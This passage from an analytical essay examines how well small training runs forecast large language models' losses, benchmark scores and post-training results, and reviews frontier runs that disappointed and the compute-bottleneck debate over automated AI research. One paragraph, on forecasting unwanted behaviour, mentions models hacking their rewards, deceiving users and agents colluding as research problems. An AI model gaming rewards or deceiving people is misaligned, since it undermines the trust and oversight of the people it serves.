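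Hu and colleagues also tested one version of the network that received only the average probability and another that received no loss information. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, the version with the average did worse than the version without loss information. The separate token probabilities evidently contain useful information that averaging removes. Still, the method needs the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so, like a forecast from a run's own loss curve, it cannot use a smaller run instead.

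A forecaster who only needs to rank models can also measure how each one processes a worked solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measures such as how highly a model ranks each token an expert wrote. Patel reports that on reasoning benchmarks left out of the fit, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss.

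### Forecasts from scores near zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a trend from models that almost always fail. They give each model a hint, such as part of a worked solution, and vary its strength H. Accuracy then depends on compute and hints together, in simplified form as

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1\log_{10}C + \beta_2H + \beta_3)$$

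where σ is the sigmoid function. A hint works like extra compute. Suppose that with a certain hint, models trained with 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP score 18 and 50 percent. Tenfold more compute then adds 1.5 inside the brackets. Without the hint, the larger model scores only 0.25 percent, which is hard to tell from zero. But three more tenfold increases add 4.5, which raises its score to 18 percent.

One test of forecasting with hints used Delphi's largest model, which scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. The best hints came from a second, stronger model that had the solution and influenced the choice of each token. With these hints, a forecast based only on models with at most a thousandth of the final compute came within 3 points of the true score. A sigmoid fitted to the ordinary scores was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the final compute reduced the error only to 12 points.

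Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The ordinary method was least accurate when it used only near-zero scores. For example, it used the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict that the largest would score almost 100 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. The true score was 12 percent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

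These results are the best evidence so far that developers can forecast an ability before small models show it. However, all the larger models already existed, so nobody has tested the method on a future run. The method also needs worked solutions, and its accuracy depended on repeated runs. Its average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 points with one seed at each size.

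### A data mix chosen by forecast

*K2-Horizon* describes a two-step forecast that the K2 team relied on for an expensive decision. The team compared three mixes of training data, one heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in instruction-style examples. For each mix, it trained 33 models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the loss on several kinds of text. It then converted the forecast losses into benchmark scores on 13 benchmarks, using earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

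| Mix | Measured at 1.5B | Forecast at 3.6B | Forecast at 7B | Forecast at 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The instruction-heavy mix was best at 1.5 billion parameters, leading at every checkpoint the team evaluated, but it was forecast to be worst at all three larger sizes. The mathematics-heavy mix ranked second throughout. The team explains that instruction-style data help small models quickly but soon stop helping, while web text helps more as models grow. The forecasts also assumed 20 trillion training tokens, at least 340 times as many as any of the small runs used, so longer training could explain part of the reversal.

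The team followed the forecast and trained its 32B model on a version of the web-heavy mix. It apparently never trained a second 32B model on the instruction-heavy mix, which it would have needed to do to test the reversal. The forecast gap was only 2.3 points, and it came from extrapolating to roughly 7,000 times the compute of the largest small run. Krajewski and colleagues found that two-step methods had errors of over 4 points per benchmark even when extrapolating much less far. Some errors would cancel in an average over 13 benchmarks or affect all the mixes equally, so the forecast may well be right, but it is weak evidence that rankings reverse at this scale.

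A benchmark score can also depend on which checkpoint a developer evaluates. After the main pretraining of its 3.7B model, the K2 team continued training on more carefully selected data. At step 20,000 of that stage, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had dropped by about 28 points and the GSM8K score by about 15. By the next checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. A developer who evaluated only the checkpoint at step 20,000 could have rejected a good recipe. The loss showed no spike, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would have given no warning of the drop. The 375B model had similar brief drops on two other benchmarks near the end of training.

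### After post-training

Post-training can change a model's scores a lot, and forecasts based on pretraining alone miss those changes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the scores attainable after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits a curve near the top of the range of scores at each level of compute, using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. Curves fitted to earlier models mostly held for later ones, except in mathematical reasoning, where the attainable score kept rising. The curve estimates what good post-training can achieve, but a particular run may fall well short of it.

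Researchers have also begun to fit scaling curves for reinforcement learning. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted sigmoid curves relating reinforcement-learning compute to scores on held-out problems. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted results in the second half. Like Hu and colleagues' method, this forecast used early results from the same run.

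Predicting a large model's reinforcement learning from a smaller model is harder, because a model that rarely succeeds may not start learning at all. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems, starting from the largest Delphi model. The model tried each problem eight times and learned from comparing the eight answers. Its success rate rose from about 4 to 29 percent. If every problem had a 4 percent chance of success at the start, all eight answers would have been wrong on 72 percent of the problems, leaving nothing to compare. At 0.4 percent, that would happen on 97 percent of them, so a somewhat weaker model could learn almost nothing from the same procedure. Learning also depends on settings such as the sampling temperature. The standard recipe uses 1.0, but for this model the reward signal collapsed above about 0.5.

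The K2 team had to adapt its post-training to each model's size. When it applied its mathematics recipe to the 0.9B model, the model's outputs lost their variety, which leaves few distinct outputs for reinforcement learning to compare. The team fixed this by alternating between mathematics and programming. Its small models also tended to get stuck repeating themselves after long training on agent tasks, which the team corrected with a short extra stage. The team found both problems by training the models, and a pretraining loss forecast would not have revealed either.

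Forecasts of unwanted behavior are far less developed. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention that hints could eventually be used to forecast collusion between AI agents and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, but they did not test any safety evaluations. The other forecasting studies described here also did not test whether small runs can predict how often a larger model will hack its rewards, deceive its users or refuse dangerous requests after post-training.

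Good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence that a model's behavior can be predicted. More compute generally makes a model's answers more accurate, but whether it makes the model more or less deceptive may depend on the post-training data and on which behavior earned rewards. Rare behavior is also hard to measure. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, a test of 10,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A forecaster who tests small models this way may have only zeros to extrapolate from, and for most unwanted behavior nobody has a worked solution to use as a hint.

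## Frontier training runs that fell short of expectations

Large training runs sometimes disappoint the companies that pay for them, which can look like evidence that nobody can predict training. But a run can fall short for several reasons:

- The final loss was higher than forecast.
- Instability, a bug or another mistake damaged the run.
- The loss matched the forecast, but the model was less useful than people had hoped.
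- Another use of the compute became more worthwhile while the run was under way.

A disappointing training run is direct evidence about predictability only if the forecast of its results was wrong or the run was damaged. A developer could forecast the loss perfectly and still misjudge what customers will pay for or how good a competitor's next model will be.

### GPT-4.5

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, developed under the code name Orion. Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that the project had missed its mid-2024 target. The runs had improved on OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the new model's operating cost.

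According to Griffin (2025), whose article *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing* closely matches the Journal's report, OpenAI tested a possible design for Orion in mid-2023 in a run called Arrakis. Training was slow, which suggested that a much larger run would take too long and cost too much. In early 2024 researchers completed a few smaller runs to build confidence, and in May they started a large one that they expected to last until November. They then discovered that the training data were less varied than they had thought, a problem the smaller runs had not revealed. Starting again would have cost too much, so they looked for more varied data and added it during the run.

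This is the clearest evidence in the case for premise 3. Small runs could miss such a problem. Suppose every document in a collection has nine near-copies. In a run on a random 0.1 percent of the collection, fewer than 1 in 100 documents would have a near-copy in the sample, so the data would look varied. The full run would process all ten versions of each document. In this example, a search for near-copies would find the problem without any training.

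In late 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. According to a passage quoted in *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, OpenAI employees thought Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee thought Orion might be no better than earlier models at programming.

A smaller improvement is consistent with a correct loss forecast, because the increase in compute was probably smaller too. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a speaker in an OpenAI discussion who says that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute, while GPT-4.5 aimed for tenfold. On the invented loss curve in the section on forecasting, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable loss by 0.7. A hundredfold increase would cut that loss from 1 to 0.49, and a further tenfold increase would cut it to 0.34. The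 second improvement is less than a third of the first, even though every loss is exactly on the curve.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That day, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the model performed as OpenAI had projected from all its earlier models, and that scaling was still bringing the same returns. Asked about reports of restarts, he said that OpenAI had also stopped, diagnosed and restarted runs for GPT-4 and its reasoning models. That is plausible, since engineers repaired several of the open runs described earlier in the same way.

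Chen's claim about performance is harder to assess because OpenAI published neither a loss forecast for GPT-4.5 nor the final loss, and he was promoting a new product. In the discussion that Lockwood quotes, which OpenAI released in April 2025, team members describe predictable test loss as a defining feature of GPT models. That statement covers the whole series and includes no figures for GPT-4.5.

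Other remarks in the discussion suggest that the forecast was not exact in every respect. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes with quotations, parts of the system scaled in ways that surprised the team, some changes made during the run helped more than expected, and the model had subtle abilities that nobody had anticipated. These remarks don't show that the loss forecast was wrong. But if the developers improved the recipe during the run, a final loss that matched the forecast would be weaker evidence of its accuracy, because the improvements could have hidden an error.

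### A good model that cost too much

The commercial disappointment is much better documented. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports clear gains over GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, did far better than GPT‑4.5 on mathematics and on one of the programming tests. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer.

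| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

Lockwood lists GPT-4.5's prices as 75 dollars per million input tokens and 150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. OpenAI described the model as a research preview and "not a replacement for GPT‑4o", and said it had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. In the headline of *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) described its capabilities as already behind those of competitors. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* notes that Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed GPT-4.5 in many areas.

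Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI then changed course. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that previously needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training. The estimate is rough and the saving varies by benchmark, but even a much smaller saving would have made another very large pretraining run hard to justify.

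According to Epoch AI, OpenAI would have needed more time, experiments and suitable data to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 at full scale. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, probably after training it with less compute than GPT-4.5. To avoid the disappointment, OpenAI would have had to foresee how well a different kind of training would work before it started the GPT-4.5 run. Better forecasts of GPT-4.5's loss would not have given it that information.

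### The summation bug

The April 2025 discussion also describes a software bug that occasionally crashed the run, about once every hundred or thousand steps in one speaker's account. The team had several other unexplained problems with seemingly different symptoms. When team members voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct answer, a fault in PyTorch's function for summing a list of numbers. OpenAI wrote its own code for most operations but used PyTorch's for some minor ones, and in rare cases the function took a code path that few other users reached. All of these problems disappeared once an engineer fixed the faulty line.

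Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says that the bug also produced wrong results without any error message. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this affected the model. The account comes from people who worked on the run, which is good evidence that the bug existed, but they were describing a problem they had solved.

Small trials easily miss faults this rare. If a crash occurs on average once in 1,000 steps, a trial of 500 steps has about a 61 percent chance of finishing without one. And if each chip is equally likely to trigger the fault, a trial with a hundredth as many chips would crash only about once in 100,000 steps.

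The team expected some bugs. One speaker says that a run is very unlikely to start without any, and another says that about half of the things that looked really bad during the run turned out to be fine. A forecaster can therefore allow time for debugging without knowing what the bugs will be. The length of the delay is harder to predict. Lockwood quotes a recollection that the estimated time to completion was at one point two years, before the team fixed several problems and performance improved.

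### Rounding errors and information from later tokens

In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described other failures in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which he had heard about from one unnamed person. He wrote that a rounding error apparently spoiled the early training of the original GPT-4. OpenAI was adding gradients from many chips in FP16, a 16-bit number format. As with bfloat16, a running total in this format stops growing once it is large enough.

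In Dwarkesh's example, a running total of 10,000 ones in FP16 sticks at 1,024. It would actually stick at 2,048, about a fifth of the correct value, because FP16 has 11 binary digits of precision and represents every whole number up to that point. Either way, the error always has the same sign, and such a bias accumulates, while random rounding errors partly cancel, as he notes.

The example also shows that a failure can appear only at large scale. Adding 1,000 ones gives the right answer, so a test at that size would not reveal the bug. But anyone who thought to check could calculate the limit of 2,048 from the number format, without training a model. If the account is true, the bug did not prevent an accurate loss forecast, since OpenAI reported that GPT-4's final loss was close to its prediction.

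Another group of failures involves the router in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4. The router usually picks the experts for each token, but under a method called expert choice, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and an early token ranks second. If a later token ranks higher, the early one loses its place. How the model processes the early token then depends on later text, which it is supposed to predict. The model can learn to use this information in training, but the later text does not exist yet when the model writes an answer.

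Dwarkesh reports a rumor that this explains why Meta's Llama 4 models were disappointing. He also says a similar problem affected Google's Gemini 2 Pro, where experts ignored some tokens when they had too many to process. He says he does not fully understand why such a small leak does so much damage. If such leaks did cause the disappointments, training loss would have been a poor warning, because extra information about the answer makes the loss look better than it should.

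Dwarkesh asked whether training runs fail in a few ways that developers will eventually learn to avoid, or whether each new scale brings new kinds of failure. His source expected new kinds to keep appearing and pointed out that numerical errors alone can take many forms. Willison (2025) quotes a similar account of working at OpenAI, in which big runs bring strange edge cases and surprises.

This is the informed opinion of people who have seen such runs, and GPT-4.5 supports it. But GPT-4.5 also suggests that training at a given scale becomes easier once developers have worked at that scale. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, yet Weights & Biases reports that the improved system would let far fewer people retrain GPT-4. Surprises may therefore be most common in the first run at each new scale, which is also the most expensive run a company has attempted.

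### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model, and said it already outperformed GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because staff doubted the improvement was large enough to justify it. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 and says the model did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

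There is reasonable evidence that Behemoth disappointed people, but little evidence about why. Meta published no loss forecast to compare with the result. The rumor about expert choice comes from one anonymous source and concerns Llama 4 in general. If it is correct, the flaw was in the design, so small models with the same design would have had it too. Researchers could have looked for it by testing small models the way people would use them, though the damage might have been too small to notice at that size.

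### OpenAI's pretraining after GPT-4o

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) claimed in *TPUv7*, a November article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI's leading researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. They presented this as a sign of how hard such runs are and how well Google's TPU chips had handled them.

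OpenAI had completed and released GPT-4.5 in the meantime, so the claim is true only if GPT-4.5 does not count as successful or as broadly deployed, which is arguable for an expensive research preview. The article cites no source. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that any run failed, because it would also be true if OpenAI had decided, as Epoch AI thinks it did, that post-training was a better use of its compute.

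In August 2026, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining issues and was working on a much larger model. This implies earlier technical problems, but the article does not describe them, and it comes from SemiAnalysis, the same firm that made the original claim.

Kan and colleagues also report the most recent case, saying that Google had quietly canceled Gemini 3.5 Pro. They had heard that the model was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous year. They blame researchers leaving and Google's decisions about who gets its compute, and do not mention a failed run or a missed forecast. They also put Google's chance of ever regaining the lead at zero. Less than three months later, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index,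 although only selected users had access to the model. That ranking is a reason to be careful with Kan and colleagues' interpretations, though it does not disprove the reported cancellation.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Most likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, commercial reception | High cost, and reasoning methods that offered more for the money | Strong: OpenAI's own test results and prices |
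| GPT-4.5, problems during training | Data with too little variety, and a summation bug | Anonymous sources for the data, OpenAI staff for the bug |
| GPT-4, early training | Rounding error in gradient sums | One anonymous source |
| Gemini 2 Pro | Experts that ignored some tokens | One anonymous source |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Unknown, possibly a design flaw | Weak |
| OpenAI's pretraining after GPT-4o | A shift to post-training, perhaps with technical problems as well | An outside analysis and an unsourced claim |
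| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Weaker than competing models | One research firm |

None of these is a documented case of a wrong loss forecast, but the companies did not publish their forecasts, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were right. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* is a second report that Gemini 2 Pro disappointed its developers. According to the report, Google employees said in late 2024 that the next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected despite more data and compute. But their expectations could have been about benchmark scores as easily as loss.

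The cases do support a limited form of premise 3. Small runs failed to reveal the lack of variety in OpenAI's data, and they could easily miss rare crashes or rounding errors that depend on the number of chips. But these are faults in particular runs. Developers found and fixed the summation bug and apparently the rounding error, which they could not have done if the cause were that training is inherently unpredictable.

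### Which failures become public

Developers have little reason to describe models they aren't proud of. Griffin notes that AI companies publish less than they used to and treat research results as trade secrets. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that GPT-5 would be a major advance. A company in that position would have a strong motive not to disclose a training loss that was worse than forecast.

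Failure rates can look much lower than they are when developers disclose successes more often than failures. Suppose 20 of 100 large runs fail, developers announce all 80 successes, and news of 5 failures leaks out. An outsider would count 5 failures among 85 runs and estimate a failure rate of about 6 percent instead of 20 percent.

Leaks can also exaggerate a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* criticized journalists for relying on noisy, vague leaks about models' supposed failure to scale. Employees disappointed by a model may be more willing to talk than those whose model performed as forecast, and a famous company's delay attracts more attention than an ordinary success. The Journal's report on Orion spread through summaries such as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With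 Uncertain Future*. These summaries look like separate confirmations, but they all depend on the same interviews.

Reports differ on what went wrong with OpenAI's Arrakis model. The Information reported that Arrakis was meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that OpenAI dropped it by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than expected. The Journal later reported that Arrakis was a test of a design for Orion, and that the problem was slow training. Both accounts could be true, but they would lead to different conclusions about what OpenAI had failed to predict.

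Companies can also choose what counts as success after seeing the result. Griffin says OpenAI had no fixed criteria for calling a model GPT-5 and that executives would decide largely by instinct. Mark Chen says the name GPT-4.5 matched what the company's scaling trends predicted, while Epoch AI thinks the project was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had published a loss forecast before the run, outsiders could have judged the result without relying on the name. Marin publishes such forecasts, but for much smaller runs than frontier runs.

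## Whether better researchers can do with fewer experiments

Several of the failures in the previous section were discovered only in very large runs. But people had chosen the design and data of those runs, and better researchers might have chosen differently. Line 4 of the argument, that better reasoning cannot replace experiments, depends on how much researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute by making better choices. Even AI companies make their forecasts conditional on compute. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, handing more and more AI development to AI leads toward a system that designs its own successor, "given enough compute".

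### The compute bottleneck objection

In Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson sets out the objection in detail before arguing against it. The skeptic he imagines accepts that AI researchers would waste less compute than people do, but regards this as a one-time gain. The skeptic argues that as the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find, so with a fixed stock of chips, progress slows however many researchers there are.

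The economic version uses the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to relate output to two inputs:

$$Y=\big[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute, L is research labor and α is the weight on compute. All three quantities equal 1 today. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed

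$$Y_{\max}=\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the cap is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace. With a ρ of −0.4, it is 2^2.5, or about 6 times. The last column of the table shows the pace with 900 times as much labor.

| ρ | Cap with unlimited labor | Pace with 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | none | 30 |

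Davidson cites economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI researchers took the value of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. The cap also depends on compute's weight. Raising that weight from one half to two thirds would lower the cap at a ρ of −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. That estimate does not help to choose between these values, because a doubling is possible even with a ρ of −1.

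### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, but automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey he mentions, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganize to use whichever input is plentiful.

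His other replies are that researchers with plenty of time could design experiments better, run them at smaller scales and stop the unpromising ones early, and that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic similarly describes its efficiency gains as building on each other. The company was describing its own competitive advantage, so this is weak evidence about how large the gains are.

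Finally, some improvements need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding, the software around a trained model that lets it use tools and divide up its work. The CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest part, but Davidson argues that a company needs only one of several routes to progress to work. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra compute, by 100,000 within a year.

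Greenblatt gives the most extreme reply, imagining unlimited AI workers who do a network's arithmetic in their heads. If their thinking can replace chips, a negative ρ cannot be right in the limit. But this doesn't refute premise 1. It also doesn't reduce the number of experiments, because each simulated run would still be one sample from the range of results across seeds.

In practice, simulating training by reasoning through each operation would also use far more hardware than it saved, since AI workers run on chips too. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP to write one token. If it wrote ten tokens to work out each multiplication or addition, simulating the training of Pythia-410M would take about 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP, two trillion times as much as the training itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly treats compute for experiments,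 for running AI researchers and for training as three separate inputs, any of which could run short.

### What five researchers expected

In Forethought's March 2024 interviews, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast, replaced the staff. This would multiply research labor by 900, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. The table shows how much faster they thought AI would progress over the longer periods they considered, and how much three changes would speed up the experimental part of a project.

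| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 5 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

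In the CES formula with equal weights, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labor corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a twentyfold speedup to about −0.07. The answers therefore cover nearly the whole range in dispute. They differ most on small experiments, where estimates run from 5 percent to tenfold. One researcher suggested choosing the smallest scale at which an experiment is still informative, which takes skill.

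"Bugs" included running an experiment that answers the wrong question, a mistake that more thought could prevent. But the researchers also said that large experiments lose little time to coding errors, because companies usually try them at a small scale first. So abundant labor would help least with the most expensive experiments. These are guesses from five people the interviewers found through their professional networks, made before AI agents could run experiments by themselves.

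### Two estimates from company records

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution from how companies responded to prices. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute K and workers H, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. It is related to ρ by ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so there is a cap if σ is below 1. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. With a σ of 1, companies use ten times as much compute per worker, and with a σ of 0 they do not change the ratio at all.

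The estimate from the baseline model was 2.58, which would mean 380 times as much compute per worker in this example and no cap on progress. The second model replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

$$E=x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here x is the gain from extrapolation. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier compute is as informative as a full-size run, x is 1,000. This model gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

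Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, and the two models support opposite explanations for this. In the baseline model, compute was getting cheaper, so the growing share suggests that companies were willingly replacing labor with it. In the second model, each experiment was getting more expensive because frontier models were growing, so the same trend suggests that companies could not do without experiments.

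Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Denain and Wu give a very different breakdown for OpenAI in 2024, with only 9.6 percent of spending on research and development compute going to the final training runs of released models. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated, and a different method lowered σ to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

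The second model also weakens Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for the frontier run and for the experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. His reply works if the company keeps aiming at a model of the same ability, but not if it always uses the saved compute to train a better one.

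Better researchers could still raise x. A fixed x does not affect the conclusion, but if researchers get better at learning from ever smaller runs, they can do more useful experiments without any new chips. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that x is small. For some purposes x already seems to be in the hundreds, since Marin forecast losses from runs about 300 times smaller, and developers have transferred learning rates over a similar range. For an ability that appears only in large models, x may be close to 1.

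### The case for experiments near the frontier

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the same problem by comparing three imaginary companies with equal total compute, 10 million chip-years each:

| Company | Researchers | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 of median quality | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 of mixed quality | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 as good as the world's best | 50 years |

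The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's total progress. If so, labor matters a great deal now, and it would be a strange coincidence if its value stopped rising exactly at the level of today's researchers. AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The essay's best guess is that it would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

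The comparison may not be symmetrical. A farm produces much less wheat if it loses most of its water, but not much more if it gets 100 times as much as it needs. One commenter points out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, while current research methods suit the current ratio. SlowCorp would do badly partly because it had no time to adapt, a problem AutomatedCorp would not have.

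The same discussion contains the strongest argument for a hard limit. Many published ideas helped small models but had no effect on large ones or made them worse. One commenter says frontier developers therefore test new methods close to the scale they care about, probably within a factor of 100 of the final compute, but admits this is a guess from outside the companies. Another doubts that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have produced tool use or reasoning models, because such models are too weak to give any signal.

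A method can also look unimportant in small runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transformer gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A researcher limited to small runs might have passed it over. The K2 team forecast that the best data mix at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at larger sizes, which is another example if the forecast is right.

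The discussion includes two good replies. The first is that transformers and mixture-of-experts designs are still in use after enormous increases in compute, so much of what researchers learned at smaller scales has carried over. The second is that a company could choose a smaller target, such as the best possible model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. It would give up about a thousandfold in scale, which the essay equates to slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress. If AI researchers improved algorithms 20 times as fast at the smaller scale, they would make up that loss in less than three months. But the plan fails if the missing abilities cannot appear at 10²⁵ FLOP.

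Davidson also replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is some evidence against a hard limit, though a single leading company may still be able to run as many of these experiments as before, because its share of the world's compute has grown.

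### Agents that choose their own experiments

In 2026 researchers began to test directly whether better judgment reduces the number of experiments needed, using AI agents that work in a loop. The agent edits some training code, trains a model, and keeps the edit if the score improves. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) examined public logs of such loops and found that 70 percent of edits helped in the first two rounds but only 43 percent did from the sixth round on, while the average gain shrank from 3.6 to 0.3 percent. This fits the prediction of Davidson's skeptic that ideas get harder to find.

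They then showed language models pairs of proposed edits, only one of which had worked, and asked which was better without revealing the results. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict counted only if the two answers agreed. Early in a loop, 82.8 percent of verdicts were right. After three or more successful edits, only 56.9 percent were, although the models gave verdicts more often. Giving the models a short list of the most similar past attempts, with their outcomes, raised the later figure to 83.5 percent. The models could not have been right that often if late outcomes were mostly luck.

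Ji and Ding built this step into working agents and compared them with ordinary ones on three tasks, using 4,000 training runs in total. The agents with better judgment matched the result that ordinary agents reached after 100 experiments in 54 experiments on an image-classification task and 63 on a forecasting task. On the third task, both kinds of agent had 100 experiments to improve a small language model. The agents with better judgment improved it by 10.7 percent on average, compared with 7.1 percent for ordinary agents.

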